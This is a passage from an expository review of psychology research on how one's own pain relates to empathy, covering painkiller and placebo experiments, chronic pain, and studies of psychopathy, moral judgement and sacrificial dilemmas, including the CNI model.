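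Hartmann and colleagues suggest that when a lot is at stake, people feel so strongly obliged to help that the pill makes no difference. The same pattern could also appear if the pill slightly reduced the weight people give to others' pain. Suppose that sparing someone a shock is worth 1 to a participant without the pill and 0.8 with it, and that she helps only if the benefit outweighs the effort of squeezing, which she weighs at 0.9. If she can prevent only one shock, she helps without the pill but not with it. If she can prevent five, the pill lowers the benefit from 5 to 4, which still easily outweighs the effort. However, on this explanation the difference between the groups should also have depended on how hard they had to squeeze, and it did not.

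The experiment also did not reproduce the earlier findings about empathy, even though it came from the same laboratory and its procedure closely resembled the one used in 2015. The pill reduced participants' own pain, but the groups did not differ significantly in how painful they thought the other person's shocks were or how unpleasant they found them to watch. These differences were no larger than 0.15 standard deviations.

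Hartmann and colleagues still think that reduced sharing of others' feelings explains the reduced helping. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rated their own shocks as less painful also found the other person's shocks less unpleasant, and those who found them less unpleasant helped less. This evidence is weak because the overall relationship between pain relief and helping wasn't significant, and some people may give low ratings to everything.

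Another result from the same experiment fits the distinction between knowing about pain and minding it. How often participants helped had almost no correlation with how painful they thought the shocks were for the other person (0.01) and a weak correlation with how unpleasant they found the shocks to watch (0.22). However, everyone knew that the shocks were supposed to be very painful, so there was little room for differences in their pain estimates to matter.

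### When pain does not stop

*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 people who had chronic pain after a spinal cord injury with 15 healthy people. On the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the injured group scored lower for empathic concern (16.7 against 20.4) and for the tendency to take other people's point of view (16.4 against 20.6), and about the same for personal distress. This is the opposite of what might be expected if feeling pain makes people more responsive to it in others.

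Participants also sorted photographs of a hand as quickly as they could by whether a needle or a cotton bud was touching it. The injured group took 942 milliseconds on average to classify the painful pictures, while the healthy group took 790. The groups were about equally fast with the harmless pictures. Galli and colleagues see the slower responses as a sign of weaker empathy. But people who have spent months in hospital may have associations with needles that could also slow them down.

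Among the injured participants, those whose pain had been more unpleasant over the previous eight months reported less empathic concern, with a correlation of −0.62. Pain in the past week was not significantly related to empathic concern. Galli and colleagues suggest that people in chronic pain become more sensitive to threats, so another person's pain makes them protect themselves instead of responding to the sufferer. If that were the main explanation, one might expect the injured participants to report more personal distress than healthy people, but they did not.

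The study can't show that pain caused the difference, because everyone in the injured group had both chronic pain and a spinal cord injury, which cuts off sensation from part of the body and changes a person's whole life. Separating the two would require a group with similar injuries and no chronic pain. An earlier study, from 2019, didn't take chronic pain into account and found that people with spinal cord injuries scored higher than others for taking someone else's point of view. The results might differ because of pain, or just because the samples were small. Galli and colleagues write that chronic pain makes people less inclined to react in a prosocial way, but they didn't give participants a chance to help anyone.

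Even if the link is causal, it doesn't contradict the painkiller experiments. Being in pain can make another person's suffering easier to imagine but also leave less attention or energy for it, so people in more pain won't necessarily be more concerned for others.

### The estimate, the weight and the action

The evidence is weakest for the claim that people's own pain determines how much pain they believe others feel. The 2015 placebo experiments suggested a sizeable effect, but the 2022 experiment did not reproduce it, and the effect of paracetamol was small and inconsistent. Braunstein and colleagues suspect that in the earlier work, participants' beliefs about their own pill biased their judgement of somebody who hadn't taken one. They also point to experiments with psilocybin, MDMA and alcohol in which participants did not know what they had taken. These drugs changed people's emotional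 responses to others but not the cognitive side of their empathy. However, *Pharmacological fMRI provides evidence for opioidergic modulation of discrimination of facial pain expressions* (2020) found that naltrexone made people less sensitive to expressions of pain.

There is better, though still mixed, evidence that dulling people's pain makes others' suffering bother them less. But being bothered by someone's suffering is different from giving it weight. The most direct sign that people can give it less weight is the drop in empathic concern after paracetamol, although the drug also dulls shared happiness. The effect on action was even smaller, since people who took a placebo painkiller were about as willing as other participants to work to spare a stranger two or more shocks.

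None of these treatments came close to removing pain. In the helping experiment, the placebo group remembered their shocks as only about a sixth less painful than the control group remembered theirs. Slightly dulling pain for an hour, in people who have been hurt many times before, may have little effect on their moral concern, even if never feeling anything at all would have a large effect.

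## Psychopathy and the pain of others

A placebo or a dose of paracetamol changes how people respond to others' pain only slightly and briefly, but people high in psychopathy respond weakly for much of their lives, often from childhood. They also do a great deal of harm, which may show what happens when somebody lacks the usual feelings about suffering, though a weak response can have several causes. A man who ignores an injured stranger may not have noticed that she is in pain, may think the pain is mild, may feel nothing about it, or may be able to feel something but never try to.

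### How psychologists measure psychopathy

The standard instrument for assessing psychopathy in offenders is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. A trained assessor interviews the offender, reads their records and rates them 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, for a total between 0 and 40. In the United States, a score of 30 or more counts as psychopathy. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 15–25% of adult prisoners and 1% of the general population reach that score.

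The items form two groups, which psychologists call factors. Factor 1 covers a person's emotions and how he treats others, with items such as superficial charm, shallow emotion and lack of empathy. Factor 2 covers an impulsive, irresponsible and antisocial way of life. People with the same total score can have very different traits. A man could score 0 for lack of empathy and still reach 30 on the other 19 items. High scorers have less empathy partly by definition, because lack of empathy is one of the items, so it is more informative to ask which kind of empathy they lack, and when.

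Outside prisons, researchers mostly use questionnaires in which people describe themselves. The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure has 58 statements about boldness (social dominance and emotional resilience), meanness (low empathy and a readiness to exploit people) and disinhibition (poor impulse control). On the Youth Psychopathic Inventory, people rate how well statements such as "I think that crying is a sign of weakness" describe them. Chang and colleagues accept that some manipulative people lie on such forms, but consider the questionnaires valid for research because their results agree well with the PCL-R.

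Results from prisoners and students can differ for several reasons. Students in a "high psychopathy" group are often just the top fifth of scorers on a questionnaire, and most would probably score well below 30 on the PCL-R. Prisoners are more likely to have long histories of drug use and violence, which may themselves affect the results. Courts imprison people for what they do, so prison samples include many people with strong antisocial traits, whether or not they are callous.

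The mixture of traits matters because callous and antisocial traits may have opposite effects on responses to others' pain. Seara-Cardoso, Viding and colleagues (2015), in *Neural responses to others' pain vary with psychopathic traits*, showed 46 men from the general population photographs of hands and feet in painful and harmless situations. Among men with similar levels of antisocial traits, the more callous and manipulative ones had weaker responses to the painful photographs in the anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex, while among similarly callous men, the more antisocial ones had stronger responses. In a group with high levels of both traits, the two effects could cancel out. The sample was small for separating traits that usually occur together (their correlation was 0.66), but researchers have found similar patterns in children with conduct problems.

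### Imagining one's own pain and a stranger's

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 121 men in a medium-security prison. Of these, 37 scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, 44 scored between 21 and 29, and 40 scored 20 or less. The researchers matched the two lower-scoring groups to the high scorers on age, ethnicity, IQ and past drug abuse. Neither prison nor drugs can therefore easily explain the differences between the groups.

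The men saw photographs of hands and feet, some in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door. Before each set, the researchers told them to imagine that these things were happening either to themselves or to someone else.

When the men imagined the injuries as their own, the high scorers responded at least as strongly as the low scorers. Activity in their right anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex was higher, which surprised the researchers. When they imagined the injuries happening to someone else, the high scorers' insula responded less than the low scorers'. The amygdala, which helps to pick out what is emotionally important, responded in all three groups when the men imagined their own pain, but when they imagined another person's, it responded less in men with higher Factor 1 scores.

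So the high scorers responded strongly to the idea of a crushed finger when the finger was supposed to be theirs.

The high scorers also had more activity than the low scorers in the ventral striatum when they imagined another person's pain. This region responds when people expect a reward, and Decety and colleagues suggest that people high in psychopathy may find others' distress pleasant or exciting. That is possible, but activity in the ventral striatum doesn't prove pleasure any more than activity in the insula proves pain. The ventral striatum activity was also only weakly correlated with Factor 1 scores (0.21).

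The insula's response to others' pain was also modestly correlated with Factor 1 (r = −0.27). Factor 1 accounted for about 7% of the variation in this response between the men, too little for anyone to tell from a brain scan whether a particular prisoner was callous.

### Able to empathise but not disposed to

Decety and colleagues told the men whose pain to imagine, but didn't ask them to feel anything about it. In another experiment from 2013, Meffert and colleagues studied offenders with psychopathy. When the offenders simply watched other people in pain, regions such as the insula and anterior cingulate cortex responded less than in the comparison group. The difference shrank when the researchers told the offenders to try to empathise.

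*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (Shane and Groat, 2018) tested whether the same is true of emotions other than empathy. Shane and Groat scanned 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Participants saw unpleasant pictures, including ones of snakes, burn victims and people crying. Before each picture, they were told to watch it naturally, to increase their emotional response or to decrease it.

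The high scorers had less activity than the other participants in several brain regions, including the left insula, when both groups just watched. When the high scorers tried to increase their response, their activity was not significantly lower than the others' in any region. It also did not differ significantly from the others' activity while just watching.

With only 15 high scorers, the lack of a significant difference is not good evidence that the groups responded equally. Some of the extra activity may also reflect effort, since participants had more insula activity when they tried to decrease their emotions than when they just watched. Shane and Groat tried to allow for this by comparing the two kinds of effort. Across all participants, trying to increase emotion produced more activity in the left insula and amygdala than trying to decrease it, so effort alone is unlikely to explain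 the result.

Jarkko Jalava and colleagues argued in 2021 that brain-imaging findings on psychopathy are less consistent than the literature makes them appear. They compared original studies of brain structure with later reviews and found that the reviews disproportionately left out results that showed no difference. Their analysis did not cover responses to others' pain, but scans of those responses call for similar caution, because researchers who measure brain activity also test many regions and can emphasise the ones that differ.

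The amygdala findings show how inconsistent the results can be. Decety and colleagues found that the amygdala responded less to others' pain in men with higher Factor 1 scores, Shane and Groat found no difference between their groups, and an earlier small study found that it responded more to unpleasant pictures in people with psychopathy. Claims about particular regions therefore deserve little confidence. The broader finding that high scorers respond less when they merely watch is more secure because several experiments have found it, though Jalava's criticism is a reason for caution here too.

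If it is correct, it suggests that being able to empathise is different from being disposed to. Someone may be able to empathise when they try, but not tend to do it without being asked.

Behavioural tests show a similar pattern for cognitive empathy. In one test, a participant counts the dots in a picture of a room that also contains a cartoon figure. The figure is irrelevant to the task, so if what it can see affects the count, the participant must have taken in its point of view automatically. Chang and colleagues conclude from a range of experiments that people high in psychopathy can take someone else's perspective when a task explicitly requires it, but often don't otherwise.

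The difference matters in ordinary life because people are rarely asked to empathise when they encounter suffering. Suppose that a man gives others' pain a weight of 1 when somebody asks him to empathise and 0.1 otherwise. He would seem normal in a test that includes the request. But if he is asked in only one of every hundred encounters with people in pain, the average weight he gives their pain is about 0.11.

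It is less clear why high scorers don't empathise spontaneously. Shane and Groat mention that they may pay less attention to emotional things or be less motivated to respond to them. If the problem is attention, reminders might help a great deal. If it is motivation, high scorers might empathise in a scanner but stop once it meant giving something up. An experiment could test this by asking people to empathise and then letting them choose whether to give something up to help.

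A normal brain response on request also doesn't prove that the person feels concern for anyone. An offender told to feel for a stranger with a trapped finger might just imagine that the finger was his own, which Decety's high scorers could evidently do. Decety and colleagues think therapists could start from this ability by having patients imagine themselves in pain before they think about someone else. But the patient would still have to care about the pain when it was someone else's.

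### Intact cognitive empathy, absent affective empathy?

People often describe psychopathy as intact cognitive empathy without affective empathy, so that a man high in psychopathy knows exactly what his victim feels but feels none of it himself. If this were true, psychopathy would be a clear example of accurate knowledge of suffering without any feeling for it.

*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022), the largest analysis of the question, combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. Groups higher in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower for affective empathy and 0.22 lower for cognitive empathy. The groups still overlap a lot. A random person from a high group would have less affective empathy than a random person from a comparison group about 61% of the time, and less cognitive empathy about 56% of the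 time.

Groups defined by antisocial behaviour showed the reverse pattern, with cognitive empathy 0.43 standard deviations lower and affective empathy only 0.11 lower. This is another reason results from prisons can mislead. A researcher who studies violent prisoners without separating the callous from the merely antisocial may attribute problems to psychopathy that are common to antisocial behaviour in general.

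Callousness and shallow emotion had the strongest links with low empathy. Their correlations with affective empathy ranged from −0.34 to −0.46, and with cognitive empathy were about −0.27. Some of this association may be circular, because callousness and empathy questionnaires contain similar questions.

Tests with right and wrong answers avoid that problem. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies in which 7,463 people had to work out what somebody else was thinking or feeling. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.126, so the traits accounted for less than 2% of the variation in performance. The corresponding correlation for schizophrenia is about 0.5 in size.

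Song and colleagues also compared tests of understanding others' thoughts with tests of understanding others' feelings. Psychopathy correlated negatively with performance on both, at −0.146 for thoughts and −0.118 for feelings, and the difference was not significant. If people high in psychopathy were skilled manipulators who only had trouble with feelings, they should have done better at judging thoughts. Song and colleagues suggest that their manipulation may be cruder than people assume, and may rely more on flattery and assumptions about people than on real insight.

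The correlation was similar whether researchers used clinical ratings or questionnaires. It was −0.170 in samples from the general population and −0.107 in samples from prisons and psychiatric institutions. These did not differ significantly, but the second estimate was so imprecise that the true correlation could be zero.

Cognitive empathy is slightly reduced in these results and affective empathy is moderately reduced, so it is wrong to describe cognitive empathy as intact and affective empathy as absent. The results are consistent with a weaker claim, that affective empathy is reduced more than cognitive empathy, particularly in callous people.

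The small deficit in cognitive empathy may partly reflect disposition rather than ability. Chang and colleagues note that people high in psychopathy often do well on simple tests, such as cartoons with a few frames, but struggle with complicated ones. In one study, callous adolescents were worse than others at judging what the characters felt in a 15-minute film of a dinner party. Following the film may take more skill than following a short cartoon, but it also takes sustained interest in other people. Neither meta-analysis can show whether someone who did poorly on such a test lacked the skill or didn't make the effort.

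Findings on pain are similar. Kaseweter, Browne and Prkachin (2022), in *Insensitivity to Suffering*, had 105 students watch 60 one-second clips of people in pain and rate each one. According to UBC Okanagan, where Kaseweter worked on the study, students with more psychopathic traits gave significantly less accurate ratings, though they did not see less pain in general. The link was strongest for callousness and antisocial behaviour. In *Psychopathic Traits and Empathy for Pain*, participants rated pictures of faces and hands, and those who scored higher for meanness generally distinguished less between the painful pictures and the harmless ones.

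So callous people may have modest difficulty detecting others' suffering and judging its severity. This difficulty seems too small to explain their conduct, because someone who slightly misjudges how much a punch hurts still knows that it hurts.

### Do they feel less pain themselves?

If people judge others' pain by their own, people high in psychopathy might underestimate it because they feel less pain. Evidence including a 2016 experiment by Sarah Brislin and colleagues links psychopathy, particularly meanness, with higher pain tolerance. In their *Pain processing and antisocial behavior* (2022), people who scored higher for meanness tolerated more pain and rated both their own pain and other people's as lower. People who scored higher for boldness also tolerated more pain. But tolerance differs from sensitivity, since a person may feel pain as sharply as anyone else and be more willing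 to put up with it.

Not every study finds such a link. In a systematic review, Alshukri, Blinkhorn and colleagues describe the results on psychopathic traits and pain as varied and inconsistent.

In *Pain sensitivity mediates the relationship between empathy for pain and psychopathic traits*, Atanassova, Brazil and colleagues tested whether people with more psychopathic traits see less pain in others because they feel less pain themselves. Hedrih (2025) reports in *People with psychopathic traits feel less pain—and assume others do too* that 74 healthy volunteers took electric shocks, had a device press on them and held a hand in water at about 2 degrees Celsius. They then rated how painful pictured situations looked. People with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to the shocks, and people less sensitive to the shocks rated the pictured situations as less painful.

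Atanassova and colleagues take this as support for the idea that reduced sensitivity to one's own pain underlies reduced empathy for others' pain. But they found the link only for pain from shocks, not from cold or pressure. If feeling less pain made people underestimate it in others, the link would probably appear for all three. The statistical method also can't establish causation. Fearless people, for instance, might play down all pain, including their own.

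*Psychopathy, pain, and pain empathy* (Alshukri, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from Liverpool John Moores University that raises the question of whether people who score high for psychopathic traits feel less pain or only report less. The team screened 369 students and tested 23 from the top fifth for these traits and 26 from the bottom fifth. A machine pressed on each student's fingernail, with the force adjusted beforehand to cause that student moderate pain. The high scorers rated the sensations at 34 out of 100 on average, and the low scorers at 40. But the two groups did not differ significantly in skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal.

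One interpretation is that the high scorers' bodies reacted normally and they either misread the reaction or played it down to seem tough. The skin measurements are too unreliable to establish this. A student's responses to repeated strong presses were barely consistent, with a reliability of 0.17, where 1 is perfect, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. It is also unclear whether the high scorers were less sensitive to begin with. They needed somewhat more force to reach moderate pain, but the difference was not significant.

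The results for other people's pain were much clearer. The high scorers rated photographs of injuries at 35 out of 100, against 57 for the low scorers, and their skin responded less to the photographs. Compared with the low scorers, they rated other people's pain nearly two-fifths lower but their own only about a sixth lower. This comparison is rough because the researchers had adjusted the force for each student, which may have removed part of any difference in the students' own pain. Even so, it does not suggest that the students' ratings of other people's pain simply reflected how much pain they felt themselves.

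Brazil, Atanassova and Oosterman (2022), in *Own Pain Distress Mediates the Link Between the Lifestyle Facet of Psychopathy*, studied imagined distress instead of physical pain. After reading about moral dilemmas, 174 people rated how much psychological pain their choice would cause them and the victims. The two ratings were closely correlated (0.63), and people with more psychopathic traits expected less distress for themselves. Participants with more callous emotions also expected to be less troubled, but they rated the victims' suffering about as high as other participants did (the correlation between callousness and the victim ratings was −0.06).

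This differs from the low ratings that Alshukri's high scorers gave to photographs. Participants learned from the stories what would happen to the victims, but had to imagine how the injuries in the photographs would feel. People with congenital insensitivity to pain likewise gave normal ratings to described events but underestimated the pain in video clips of accidents. Both groups may know how much things hurt but be slow to apply that knowledge unprompted, although no experiment has given them the same tasks.

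Congenital insensitivity counts strongly against the idea that feeling little pain makes people callous. People high in psychopathy feel at most slightly less pain than others. Danziger's patients felt none in his tests, yet they described themselves as about as empathic as other people. If low sensitivity to pain were enough to cause callousness, these patients should be far more callous than people high in psychopathy. By contrast, Decety's participants who scored high in psychopathy responded strongly when they imagined their own pain but weakly when they imagined somebody else's.

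Low sensitivity to pain could still lead callous people to underestimate other people's pain, because they have felt only mild pain themselves and have little motivation to imagine anything worse. Among Danziger's patients, the least empathic tended to see the least pain in the accidents. Researchers could test for this effect by giving people with congenital insensitivity a psychopathy questionnaire alongside the video clips. If pain insensitivity matters only in combination with callousness, the few callous patients should judge the accidents much less accurately than the rest.

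## Psychopathy and judgements of right and wrong

People high in psychopathy respond less than others to a stranger's pain, but they might still judge correctly that it is wrong to cause it. But if people learn that hurting others is wrong by feeling for the victims, those high in psychopathy should also make unusual moral judgements. Psychologists have mostly tested this by asking people to judge written descriptions of acts.

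### Breaking a rule and hurting somebody

One of the earliest tests uses the moral/conventional distinction. Some acts, such as hitting someone, are wrong whatever the rules say, while others, such as talking in class, are wrong only because a rule forbids them. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether children understand this difference. A child hears about a transgression and is asked whether it was wrong, why, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or at a school with no rule against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children draw the distinction by their fourth birthday. They say it would be fine to wear pyjamas to a school that allowed it, but that pushing someone off a swing would be wrong even if the school allowed it.

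In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this test to 20 offenders in custody for murder or manslaughter, ten with psychopathy and ten without. Blair thought that children learn to treat harm as especially bad because a victim's distress upsets them. He therefore predicted that offenders who had never been upset by a victim's distress would treat the rule against hitting like any other, and say that hitting would be fine if someone in charge allowed it.

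The offenders with psychopathy did fail to draw the distinction, but they made the opposite mistake. The philosopher Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that they tended to say no transgression was acceptable, no matter who allowed it, which meant treating talking in class like hitting.

Blair thought the offenders with psychopathy were strict about every rule because they wanted to look good. Offenders who hope to be released have a reason to show that they take rules seriously, and if they can't tell which rules are moral, it is safest to be strict about all of them. This is plausible, but an offender who knew the difference might also be strict about everything. The explanation also makes Blair's theory hard to refute, since mistaking moral rules for conventions and mistaking conventions for moral rules would both count in its favour. Blair also found that the offenders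 with psychopathy mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the others did when they said why an act was wrong. This is harder to explain as an attempt to impress, since mentioning the victim's welfare would surely have made them look better.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy to sort a list of acts into those that were morally wrong and those that were wrong only by convention. They told the prisoners in advance that half the acts belonged in each group. This removed the incentive to call every act morally wrong, because anyone who did so would misclassify half of them.

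The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but their IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits helped to explain their performance. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

This experiment was more than five times the size of Blair's, so its result deserves more weight. But its prisoners were told that there was a distinction to find, which makes it easier to draw, and Blair's offenders were not. Both results could be correct if psychopathy affects moral distinctions as it seems to affect empathy, so that people with psychopathy can make them when asked but often don't otherwise. Alternatively, Blair's result may not be typical, since each of his groups had only ten offenders.

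Findings in young people also conflict. In 1997 Blair reported that children with psychopathic tendencies also had trouble telling moral rules from social ones, more so than other children with emotional and behavioural problems. But *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits who accurately identified which acts broke moral rules and which broke only social ones.

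The test may also measure something other than moral understanding. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker found that ordinary children stopped drawing the distinction when the conventional transgressions seemed as serious as the moral ones. So someone who fails the test may just have unusual views about how serious it is to break a rule. After reviewing this test and five other kinds of test, Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded in 2013 that any deficits in moral judgement people with psychopathy may have are much subtler than their behaviour would suggest.

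### Sacrificing one person to save several

Everyone has heard that hitting is wrong, so a prisoner could pass Turiel's test by repeating what he has been told. Sacrificial dilemmas are harder to answer this way because people disagree about them.

In 2010 the psychologist Maaike Cima and colleagues gave 21 dilemmas to 14 Dutch offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 men from the general population. All three groups were more willing to accept harm done from a distance, such as diverting a trolley with a switch, than harm done by physical contact, such as pushing a man off a footbridge. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted either kind. But the offenders with psychopathy seemed to react less emotionally in general. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in theirs. Cima and colleagues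 concluded that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but do not care.

Two years later, Michael Koenigs and colleagues did find a difference. Prisoners with psychopathy were more willing than other prisoners to accept harm done from a distance. Those who also had low anxiety were more willing to harm someone directly if it would save more lives.

In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues suggested that such results conflict because researchers ask different questions. They gave 102 French students ten sacrificial dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and the ventilation system can divert the fumes to a room where one patient is asleep. For each dilemma, the students said whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save the others, and whether they would do it.

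Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the one person, but not more likely to call this acceptable. Callous and manipulative traits accounted for this pattern. For every ten points higher a student scored on a scale of these traits, the odds of choosing the sacrifice were about 1.5 times as high. The odds of calling it acceptable were about 1.1 times as high, which was not a significant increase.

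In half of the dilemmas, the person to be sacrificed was a relative, such as a cousin. Students were much less willing to sacrifice a relative, though no less likely to call it acceptable. Callous students were not especially willing to sacrifice a relative compared with a stranger.

The evidence for a gap between judgement and choice is weak. Tassy and colleagues analysed judgement and choice separately, and a significant result for one but not the other doesn't show that the two results differ. The effect of total psychopathy scores on choice only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and the sample included only 11 men.

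The gap probably doesn't explain why Cima and Koenigs disagreed either. Cima's team reports asking "Would you X?", which is a question about choice, although Tassy and colleagues thought it had asked whether the acts were moral. Researchers still often treat the two questions as the same. PsyPost's *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths* describes a more recent experiment with psychiatric patients, in which participants indicated whether acts were morally permissible by answering a question that began "Would you".

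A better explanation may be that different psychopathic traits have different effects. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, offenders' total PCL-R scores had no meaningful relationship with their moral decisions, but the four groups of traits within the total did, some in opposite directions. Two samples with the same average score could therefore give different answers if one was more callous and the other more impulsive.

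### Frightening someone without touching them

Dilemmas about killing make it hard to tell whether people object to the victim's injury or to the victim's distress. Cardinale and Marsh (2015) separated the two in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*. They suspected that people high in psychopathy have particular trouble understanding why fear is bad. They quote a sex offender who told an interviewer that he did not really understand his victims' fear, because he had been frightened himself "and it wasn't unpleasant".

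In the first experiment, 40 people rated how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone, including threats such as "You better watch your back". Those with more psychopathic traits found the frightening statements more acceptable (r = 0.35). But their concern about harm, as measured by a questionnaire about moral values, was not significantly lower (r = −0.13).

People with more psychopathic traits were also less likely to say that the threats would frighten them, and this statistically accounted for part of the link between their traits and their moral judgements. This fits the idea that people judge the fear they cause others by how afraid they would be themselves, though a correlation among 40 people can't establish that.

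The questionnaire and the statements differed in many ways besides fear and harm, so Cardinale and Marsh then wrote stories that differed only in these two. In one, a stranger in a park laughs at you, and you throw a large rock at him. The story has four versions:

- He sees the rock coming, cries out, and it knocks him unconscious.
- It knocks him unconscious from behind, before he can be afraid.
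- He sees it coming and cries out, but you have aimed to miss.
- You aim to miss from behind, and he never notices.

Across two experiments, 90 people judged how acceptable such acts were. The half with lower psychopathy scores rated frightening the stranger as worse than missing him without his noticing, while the half with higher scores did not rate the two significantly differently. But both halves rated hitting him as worse than missing him, by about the same margin.

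The high scorers rated the victims as no less frightened than the low scorers did, so they knew that the victims were afraid. Cardinale and Marsh had deliberately made the fear obvious, so the stories could not test whether high scorers would notice subtler signs of it. But the high scorers did not seem to think that the fear made the act worse. In the four steps from suffering to help, they detected and estimated the fear but gave it little weight.

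Cardinale and Marsh think that people with high psychopathy scores can judge physical harm normally because everybody learns that it is wrong to injure people. A rule against merely frightening people is less familiar, so people may have to work out why frightening someone is wrong from how the victim feels. Knowledge learned from others may make up for a missing response, as it may in people who have never felt pain, but only in the situations it covers.

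These experiments were small, and the "high" scorers were the upper half of participants recruited from a university and the surrounding community. In the second experiment with the stories, the difference between the two halves narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). When Cardinale and Marsh used everyone's exact scores and allowed for high scorers being more lenient about every story, they found no significant linear relationship between psychopathy and judgements about fear. They suggest that high scorers reason differently, which would produce a jump between low and high scorers rather than a gradual change. Both experiments produced the same pattern, which makes the finding more credible, but larger samples would be needed to confirm a jump.

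### Consequences, norms and doing nothing

In a 2018 meta-analysis of research on psychopathy and moral judgement, Marshall and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.16 between psychopathy and utilitarian answers to dilemmas. Psychopathy therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers.

Such a small effect helps to explain why the earlier experiments had conflicting results. A correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between two groups. If Cima's offenders with psychopathy had differed that much from the men in the general population, an experiment the size of Cima's would have failed to detect the difference about four times in five.

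Even this small effect does not show that people high in psychopathy care more about saving lives. Guy Kahane and colleagues, in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, found a correlation of 0.29 between utilitarian answers and callous traits, which they measured with statements such as "I am not concerned about the losers". When people who agree with such statements endorse pushing a man off a bridge to save five workers, concern for the workers is unlikely to be their reason.

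*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews research using the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model, which is designed to distinguish the possible reasons for such an answer. Someone who says "push" may care a lot about the consequences, care little about the norm against killing, or just prefer acting to doing nothing. The model estimates each of these separately.

The model uses people's answers to four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, you direct a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. The virus would not kill her, but the only medicine that can stop it from spreading would, because of a rare vulnerability. In the first version, the virus is deadly to children and old people, so giving her the medicine would save lives overall. In the second, it causes only stomach cramps. People who care about the consequences should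 give the medicine in the first version but not in the second, while those who follow the norm against killing should refuse in both.

In the other two versions, the norm of saving a life requires you to act. The student will die unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment, which might spread the virus. The virus is deadly in one version and only causes cramps in the other, and the consequences favour sending her home only in the version with cramps.

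The model then treats each answer as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability C, the person chooses the option with the better consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability N, the person follows the norm.
3. If neither happens, the person does nothing with probability I, and acts with probability 1 − I.

The chance that someone gives the medicine when the virus is deadly is therefore C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). When the virus causes only cramps, the chance is (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The difference is C, so a person's sensitivity to consequences is how much more often they give the medicine when the virus is deadly than when it causes only cramps. In practice, researchers estimate all three values together from answers to many dilemmas.

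An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that Anna has a C of 0.3, an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.6. Ben is less sensitive to consequences (0.25), much less sensitive to norms (0.2) and less inclined to do nothing (0.5). The model predicts that they would act this often:

| Version of the dilemma | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal medicine to stop a deadly virus | 44% | 55% |
| Give the fatal medicine to stop stomach cramps | 14% | 30% |
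| Send the student home, risking stomach cramps in others | 79% | 70% |
| Send the student home, risking deaths | 49% | 45% |

Ordinary sacrificial dilemmas are like the first row, where Ben seems more utilitarian than Anna even though he cares less about the consequences. His weaker concern for consequences shows in the second row, where he is about twice as likely as she is to kill the student just to spare other people stomach cramps.

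People high in psychopathy resemble Ben. Gawronski and Ng combined the available studies and found that psychopathy had a correlation of −0.45 with sensitivity to norms, −0.15 with sensitivity to consequences and −0.16 with the preference for inaction. The first correlation is strong by the standards of personality research, though it leaves about four-fifths of the variation in sensitivity to norms unexplained.

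Of the three links, only the one with norms has appeared consistently. Several studies, including ones in China, Poland, Britain and the United States, did not find the link with consequences, and some in China, Britain and the United States did not find the link with inaction. The safer conclusion is therefore that people high in psychopathy are no more concerned than others about the greater good, not that they are less concerned.

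Callousness, lack of remorse, lying and manipulation contributed more to the link with norms than impulsive and antisocial traits did. In four other studies, people with more empathic concern were more sensitive to norms, but not reliably more sensitive to consequences. This suggests that concern for others makes people especially reluctant to harm the person in front of them, but that they may weigh the total number of lives in some other way.

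Careless answers could produce part of the overall pattern. Someone who clicked at random would score 0 on C and N and 0.5 on I. They would also get a middling score on a psychopathy questionnaire, which is higher than most people's. Many of these studies recruited paid participants online, some of whom may not have read the dilemmas closely. However, random clicking should raise scores for impulsive traits as well as callous ones, so it doesn't easily explain why callous and manipulative traits mattered more.

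Research with the model also casts doubt on Tassy's claim that psychopathic traits affect only what people say they would do. People in general are less sensitive to norms when they say what they would do than when they judge whether an act is acceptable, but they are also more inclined to do nothing. In an ordinary dilemma, where following the norm means doing nothing, these opposing effects may cancel out. However, the link between psychopathy and weak sensitivity to norms appears with both kinds of question.

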